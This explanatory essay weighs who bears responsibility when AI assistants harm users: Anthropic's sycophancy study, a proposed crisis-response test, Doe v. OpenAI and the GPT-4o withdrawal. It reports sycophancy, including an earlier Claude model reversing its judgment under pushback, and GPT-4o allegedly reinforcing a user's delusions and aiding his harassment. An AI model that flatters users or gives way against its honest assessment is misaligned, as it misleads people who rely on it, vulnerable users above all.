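The researchers identified which kinds of pushback tend to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. In training, the model produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the constitution.

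Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time, on conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave each new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and had it continue. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rates also fell across the other subjects.

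In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

#### Why the study can't prove that the retraining worked

Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many ways besides its training on artificial conversations about relationships, and any of them might have reduced sycophancy. For example, a model that better remembers what somebody said earlier would be harder to mislead. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't make a causal claim without knowing how the new model would have behaved if it had not received this training.

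Anthropic describes the improvement on other subjects as the training generalising, which is possible, but some general change in the model would also be expected to improve results everywhere. To find out whether the relationship conversations caused the improvement, Anthropic could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one receives those conversations, and then give both the same test.

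The test conversations were also atypical, because they came from people who chose to send feedback and Anthropic selected ones in which an earlier model had failed. The halved rate therefore doesn't mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Claude also did the grading, although staff checked a small number of results by hand.

For an employer choosing an assistant, the study is still useful evidence that newer models give in less easily under difficult conditions. It is less reassuring about referrals. Claude usually acknowledged its limits on high-stakes questions, such as medication doses, and recommended a professional, but some people said they were asking Claude because they couldn't reach or afford one. This objection is weaker in the case of the suicidal programmer, because crisis lines are free to call. Someone who needs months of therapy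 may be unable to follow the advice to see a therapist, even if it is correct. Anthropic plans to develop tests for high-stakes subjects, with particular attention to people who have no alternative.

### A test for workplace assistants

None of these tests used an assistant that an employer had instructed to do only coding or office work. A model that responds well in ChatGPT or Claude.ai is more likely to respond well in an employer's tool, but an instruction to discuss only code could override some of its training.

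A vendor could run such a test fairly cheaply. It might write 20 messages, including explicit statements, hints, jokes and harmless programming jargon, and insert each one into recorded coding sessions at ten minutes, one hour and four hours. It could repeat this under four sets of instructions, ranging from none to "discuss only code", and collect five replies each time.

20 messages × 3 session lengths × 4 sets of instructions × 5 replies = 1,200 replies

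A clinician who spent two minutes on each reply would need 40 hours to read them all. The vendor would learn whether long sessions or strict instructions made the replies worse, and whether the assistant interrupted people who were only talking about killing a computer process.

A clean result would still leave some risk. If 300 replies to serious messages contained no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails once in a hundred times has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 replies without a mistake:

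0.99³⁰⁰ = about 0.05

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent. Repeated replies to the same 20 messages are not, so the vendor would need more varied messages to be equally confident.

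## How knowledge, control and benefit divide responsibility

A clinician could check in about a working week how an employer's coding assistant answers suicidal messages. Neither the developer nor the employer currently has to arrange this check, and each can assume the other has done it. To decide who should arrange it, it helps to separate blame for past harm, the duty to compensate an injured person, and the duty to prevent further harm. People call all three "responsibility", but they can fall on different parties.

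### Blame, compensation and prevention

If the assistant gives the suicidal programmer a bad reply and the programmer is seriously injured, an engineer who ignored similar replies in testing is to blame, but one who tested carefully and found none is not. A company may owe compensation even if it is not to blame, as when a careful bottler has to pay for a bottle that burst. The duty to prevent further harm can fall on someone who had nothing to do with the injury, such as a company that buys the assistant a month later and finds the problem in its records.

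*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives a good example of compensation without blame. A tax on every dose finances the American fund for vaccine injuries. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

An excuse may remove one kind of responsibility but not another. A developer that could not have known about a problem in March isn't to blame for an injury the problem caused that month, but it still has to fix the problem once it learns of it in April.

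### Testing the argument for developer responsibility

The argument for making a developer responsible for an unplanned use runs as follows:

1. The developer knows, or should know, that people use its model in a certain risky way.
2. It can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.
3. It gains from the use.
4. Anyone who knows of a risk, can reduce it at a reasonable cost and gains from the activity behind it ought to reduce it.
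5. So the developer ought to reduce the risk, even though it never planned the use.

The conclusion is about prevention. To blame the developer, one would also have to show that it failed to act.

Knowledge creates little duty unless the person who has it can do something about the risk. The Data & Society researchers who followed eighteen chatbot users, for example, know a lot about relational drift, but they can't change how any chatbot replies.

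Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) examine knowledge and control together in the philosophy paper *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They start from a modest duty of care, under which people should prevent harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and that they have the power to prevent. Then they compare novels, video games and chatbots. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose. Goethe couldn't watch people read the book or change the copies they owned. The makers of online games can do more. Riot Games, for example, used *League of Legends* player data to identify abusive behaviour and intervene automatically. A chatbot company can go further, because it can often monitor individual conversations and change the product while people are using it.

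Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company bears more responsibility than a novelist, even though the novelist chooses every word and the company doesn't. The company can't predict which users will become attached to a chatbot, but it can expect that some will, and it can respond when it sees this happening.

Their paper treats a chatbot as a fictional character in the user's game of make-believe. This fits a woman who customised ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and said she didn't believe he was real. It doesn't fit the office worker who asks about two medicines and takes the answer as fact, or the programmer who wants help with a real release. The main conclusion still applies to them, because the comparison of what Goethe and a chatbot company can see and change doesn't depend on the theory of fiction. The conclusion is weaker for a developer that can't see an employer's conversations,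 although that developer can still test the model.

Control doesn't create much of a duty by itself either. An electricity company could stop every bad reply by cutting off a data centre, but it doesn't know what the replies say and would stop all the good ones too. The developer can make a narrower change, such as adding a safeguard to a coding assistant. On the illustrative figures used earlier, that safeguard would cost $3.2 million a year and bring an expected benefit of $20 million.

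Hilbert uses a comparison to dice to answer a possible objection from developers, that they don't control replies nobody wrote. Whoever makes a die chooses how many sides it has and how they are weighted, even without choosing how any roll will land. A developer can likewise make dangerous replies rarer without knowing what the model will write next. Hilbert claims more broadly that responsibility follows the intentions people put into a system when they set its goals, train it and deploy it. That claim is less useful for unplanned uses, because nobody intended them. In those cases Hilbert grades responsibility by what each party knew or should have known, so the argument again depends on the first premise.

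Benefit matters less than knowledge or control in preventing harm. A charity that gave lonely people a chatbot would still have to correct a dangerous reply it knew about, even if it earned nothing from the chatbot. A pension fund with shares in a chatbot's developer profits from every subscription but can't correct the chatbot's replies.

It is also unclear how much a developer gains from the programmer's message. If the employer pays a fixed price per programmer, a personal conversation brings in no extra revenue and costs a little to run. The developer mainly gains from selling a model general enough to answer almost anything. Consumer chatbots are different, because people who confide in one may keep paying for it. Voinea and colleagues think this is why companies design chatbots to keep people emotionally engaged, but they infer the motive from the designs and incentives and don't document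 it for any company.

Benefit matters more in deciding who should pay for harm. When nobody was careless, it seems fairer for the company that profited to bear the cost than to leave it with the injured person. But the argument for preventing harm does not depend on who benefits.

### The problem of many hands

Several companies may contribute to one AI product, and each can truthfully say that its part would have done no harm without the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". Suppose the developer trained a model that sometimes misses hints about suicide. A second company built the assistant to drop the oldest messages in long sessions, and these included an earlier hint from the programmer. The employer then told the assistant to discuss only code. The bad reply might not have happened without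 all three decisions.

Hilbert suggests asking which of each party's choices shaped the reply, whether those choices contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the party should bear. The last question is the hardest, because outsiders can rarely trace a reply to one decision. To answer it, Hilbert draws partly on the American law on toxic waste sites, under which a polluter that wants to pay less must show that its share was smaller. This rule would suit AI products fairly well, since the companies, not the injured person, have the records.

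Shares make sense for compensation because the family should recover its loss only once. If the employer pays more, the developer can pay less. But prevention doesn't work like that. Suppose the developer and the employer could each run a test that finds 80% of the dangerous replies, and that the tests are independent:

both test: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the dangerous replies remain

one tests: 20% remain

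each relies on the other: 100% remain

In practice more than 4% would remain, because both companies' tests might miss the same hints. Even so, the employer's duty to test doesn't reduce the developer's. Their shares of blame don't have to add up to 100% either. If both companies knew about the problem and did nothing, one company's carelessness doesn't make the other less to blame.

### Warning people after a sale

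American product law recognises that a seller may learn about a danger too late to put a notice on the box. Section 10 of the 1997 restatement on product liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn people after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Such a seller would give a warning when all of the following are true:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
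2. It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. It can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

Suppose the developer discovers that its model responds badly to hints about suicide after several hours of technical work. The developer knows which employers license the model, and they probably don't know about the problem. They can act on a warning by changing their instructions or adding a safeguard, and emailing them takes little effort. If the risk is substantial, the developer should warn them. Warning the programmer directly would do less good, since someone in crisis may be unable to act on a notice about the limits of language models.

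The restatement requires much less of sellers for repairs. Under Section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to, although a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. This makes sense for lawnmowers, because the maker would have to trace thousands of them, persuade the owners to return them and pay for the work.

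A developer that hosts its own model, by contrast, can correct it for everybody at once. OpenAI needed only about 24 hours to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. If the developer just warns employers, they have to protect themselves from a problem it could have removed. The developer should therefore warn them at once, restrict the dangerous feature if necessary, and then correct and retest the model.

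Courts could reach a similar result without changing the rule on recalls. A hosted model produces each reply on the company's servers, so a court might decide that the company supplies the product again with each use. The company would then have to show that the current design was reasonably safe, no matter when the user first subscribed. Hilbert identifies the law's focus on the time of sale as a gap and wants clearer duties to monitor and respond after release.

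Developers of open-weight models can publish a warning and a better version, but they can't correct downloaded copies. After release, their position is closer to that of Goethe, who could publish a revised edition but not alter the first. Hilbert suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for such a model could move towards the people who deploy and use it. This seems right for a hospital with engineers who can test the model, but less so for a hobbyist's users, who may never see the warning. The original developer also chose to give up control, so it should have tested the model more thoroughly before release.

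### Doe v. OpenAI and notice of a specific danger

A developer may know that some of its users are dangerous without knowing who they are. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the company allegedly received much more specific information. An anonymous San Francisco woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026), prepared by lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. He allegedly used GPT-4o to write dozens of reports about her that looked like psychological assessments, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%.

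According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologised. Over the following days he complained to OpenAI's safety team that his paid subscription was still missing, and sent a link to a report that named Doe. The team replied on 31 August with advice about logging in. He answered that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them.

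On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave his name and email address, explained how he was using ChatGPT to stalk her, and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the next day that the report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. On 31 December he allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family. He was in custody by late January, facing four felony charges over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon.

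OpenAI's general knowledge that some users show signs of psychosis or mania is a reason to train and test its models, but the company can't use it to identify which accounts to examine. An automated flag identifies a specific account but may be wrong. This man had filled his account with theories about breathing and suffocation, which the software may have mistaken for plans to hurt people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) similarly suggests that a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" probably concerned his belief that mothers' sleep apnoea harms unborn babies. If the flag was a mistake, the employee who restored the account may have been right about weapons but still failed to see that the man was seriously ill.

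The complaint also suggests that this employee could see that conversation and another titled "Violence list expansion". But Doe knows both titles from a screenshot the user sent in late September, which doesn't show that they existed in August. She had no access to his chat logs when she sued, and much of her account relies on what he sent her.

Doe's own report is stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew. It identified a user, a victim and a method, and she offered to supply documents. Law360 reports that in the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. If OpenAI received Doe's email, it can't make that argument about the harassment she described.

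After a report like hers, someone should promptly examine the account, restrict it if the report is credible, and tell the sender what happened. This takes much less work than searching a billion people's conversations for danger. The report shouldn't lead to an automatic ban, because an abusive person could use a false one to silence a former partner.

A warning about one danger does not give a company notice of every other danger. When Judge Seeborg allowed the Soelberg estate's federal case to continue, he said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the defendant knew about. Those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Doe's email told OpenAI about stalking, so it is stronger evidence that the company should have expected more harassment than that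 it should have expected bomb threats.

She would also have to show what a ban in November would have prevented. The man had been harassing her for seven months by then, he didn't need ChatGPT to leave threatening voicemails, and he could have used another chatbot. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts most of her legal claims. Courts seldom award damages for emotional distress alone, and the First Amendment may protect what the chatbot wrote. He thinks a defamation claim might have a better chance, but the complaint doesn't include one. OpenAI could therefore be to blame for ignoring her without being legally liable to her.

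#### Where the case stands

Doe's lawyers quickly filed an *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), seeking an emergency order requiring OpenAI to block the man and stop him from opening new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, which the company said was when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply to Doe in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release from custody, which a criminal court ordered on 8 April.

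No published report appears to give the outcome of the May hearing or any later ruling, and no court is known to have decided whether OpenAI is liable.

OpenAI argued that a complete ban would violate the man's right to free speech. He wasn't a party to the case, so he had no chance to object. The Volokh Conspiracy treats the free-speech concern as serious but points out that OpenAI could ban him voluntarily without any constitutional problem. This is a good reason to expect companies to act on credible reports themselves, since a court that orders them to act has to consider the rights of someone who may not be a party to the case.

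### Whether liability rewards not looking

If a developer becomes liable for whatever it finds in its logs, its lawyers may advise it not to look. The words "should know" in the first premise solve part of this problem, because they make a developer that avoids an inexpensive and obvious search responsible for what the search would have found. But not looking would still give the developer some advantage, since a family can prove actual knowledge with one internal email but needs experts to prove what a careful company would have discovered.

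Courts and lawmakers could reduce the advantage of not checking for problems by treating a reasonable search and a prompt response as evidence of care. A developer that found 50 bad replies and corrected the model within a week should be better off in court than one that never checked.

Monitoring conversations can also expose a provider to lawsuits. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside contractors review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A provider with a duty to monitor use should therefore favour counts and summaries, and have people read individual conversations only for a specific reason, such as a report like Doe's.

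### Whether adults may choose their own tools

Adults decide for themselves whether to confide in a friend, a priest or a diary, and a developer that forbids them to confide in a chatbot treats them like children. This is a good objection to banning personal conversations or reporting them to an employer, but a weak one to improving the chatbot's replies, since people are still free to confide in a chatbot that answers questions about suicide carefully.

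The objection also assumes that people chose the use. Many participants in the Data & Society study drifted into it, and the programmer uses the assistant because an employer bought it. Doe did not choose her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT.

A developer owes less to someone who understands the risk and chooses to take it. If an adult knows that a chatbot tends to agree with them and still prefers it to a therapist, the developer has no duty to make them stop. The developer should still make sure that the information is accurate and that the chatbot doesn't discourage them from seeing other people.

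### Whether deployers know the setting better

Developers can fairly say that an employer knows far more about its own staff than they do. The employer knows which country its staff work in, who is awake at one in the morning and whether the firm pays for counselling. The developer may not even know that the product is a coding assistant. Hilbert therefore holds deployers responsible for the setting, including the audience, safeguards and warnings, and developers responsible for the model's general behaviour and known failings.

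The employer usually knows much less about those failings. It can't guess that a model handles the word "suicide" well but misses hints after four hours, and a firm with twenty employees may have nobody who could find out. So the developer can leave the setting to the employer only if it tells the employer what to watch for. If the employer has been told and still instructs the assistant to ignore personal messages, much of the responsibility moves to the employer. Some stays with the developer, because it can build in a minimum that the employer can't override, as Anthropic tries to do for emergencies.

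### The care gap

The most difficult objection to restriction is that it hurts people who have nobody else. Some participants in the Data & Society study used chatbots because they couldn't get or afford therapy. If a chatbot stopped talking about distress, they would probably get no help at all.

Suppose 1,000 such people confide in a chatbot, and it clearly helps 50 of them and seriously harms two. Refusing to talk to any of them would prevent both harms but deprive 50 people of help. Training the chatbot better might reduce the number harmed to one while still helping the 50. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because researchers would need to follow similar people who had no chatbot. A death also can't be offset by giving 50 people a pleasant evening. But the example shows why a developer that can improve the replies should usually do that before considering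 a ban.

But the care gap does little to excuse a bad product. People with no alternative depend most on the quality of the system's answers and are least able to get a second opinion. A company that defends use for emotional support because therapy is expensive should be willing to check whether its users are better off months later.

Voinea and colleagues accept that withdrawing a chatbot may be right if it keeps causing grave harm in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts to fix it. They would weigh the remaining risk against the chatbot's benefits and any safer alternatives. A programmer may already have a safer coding assistant available, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year may not feel that another one can replace it.

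### What OpenAI owed the users of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

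When OpenAI announced the withdrawal of GPT-4o, it acknowledged that some users would be frustrated. It said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, although plaintiffs in several lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for deaths and delusions.

The announcement gave no number of people. If the 0.1% referred to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, the calculation would be:

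0.001 × 800,000,000 = 800,000 people

The true number on a given day was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT daily than weekly. Not everyone who chose GPT-4o depended on it emotionally, and some preferred it for writing.

Users' attachment to a product doesn't oblige a company to run it forever. Such a duty would give companies a reason to withdraw popular models early, and would have made it unwise for OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. It would be especially hard to defend for a model that may have reinforced some users' delusions, since the people most attached to it might include those it was hurting.

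OpenAI knew by August 2025 that some people relied on GPT-4o. It restored the model partly for them, charged for access and promised notice. This encouraged them to keep relying on it, so OpenAI owed them a careful ending, including enough time to adjust, a plain explanation, an easy way to keep their conversations, and a replacement tested with people who were attached to GPT-4o. Fifteen days is reasonable notice for changing a writing tool, but it seems short for someone who has talked to the model every day for a year. An urgent danger could justify less notice.

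The law gives little guidance so far. In March 2026 a Vermont man asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its software, mainly because he believed that four entities in it would be lost. The Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026) denied the request. Judge Daniel Richardson held that the man couldn't bring claims on the entities' behalf. He also treated access to the platform as a contract matter and the man's own claimed loss as lost income, which money could compensate. The order doesn't name the model, and refusing emergency relief doesn't settle what a company owes people who rely on its product.

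### Who owes what to the programmer

In the programmer's case, the developer has the most control over how the model replies, and the employer over the setting. The programmer has little control over either. The duties might therefore be divided as follows.

| When | Developer | Employer | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| before staff use the assistant | train and test the model for crises in long technical sessions; tell employers about known weaknesses | leave room for emergencies in the instructions; try some difficult messages; tell staff who can read the logs and where to get help | read clear safety information |
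| while staff use it | look for patterns where contracts and privacy allow; correct the model | pass on reports of bad replies; avoid using the logs to watch individuals | report a bad reply if able to |
| after a report of a specific danger | examine it promptly, limit the danger and answer the person who reported it | offer help and send the developer what it needs, with as few personal details as possible | none while in crisis |
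| before withdrawing it | give notice and explain the change | tell staff, and point those who relied on it to other support | none |

A company that builds an assistant on another company's model shares the model developer's duties to the extent that it can test and change the assistant.

The programmer's duties are light because someone who is suicidal shouldn't lose compensation for typing a message into the wrong tool, even if a workplace rule reserved the assistant for code. A user who sets out to hurt someone else is still to blame for that, however badly the assistant responds.

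After an injury, the developer should bear most of the cost if its model missed a plain statement that it could have learned to recognise. The employer should bear most of the cost if it deleted a crisis instruction to save space after the developer had warned that the model needed one. If neither company tested anything, both are to blame. The family should still recover its loss only once, from whichever company can pay, and the companies can then argue about their shares.
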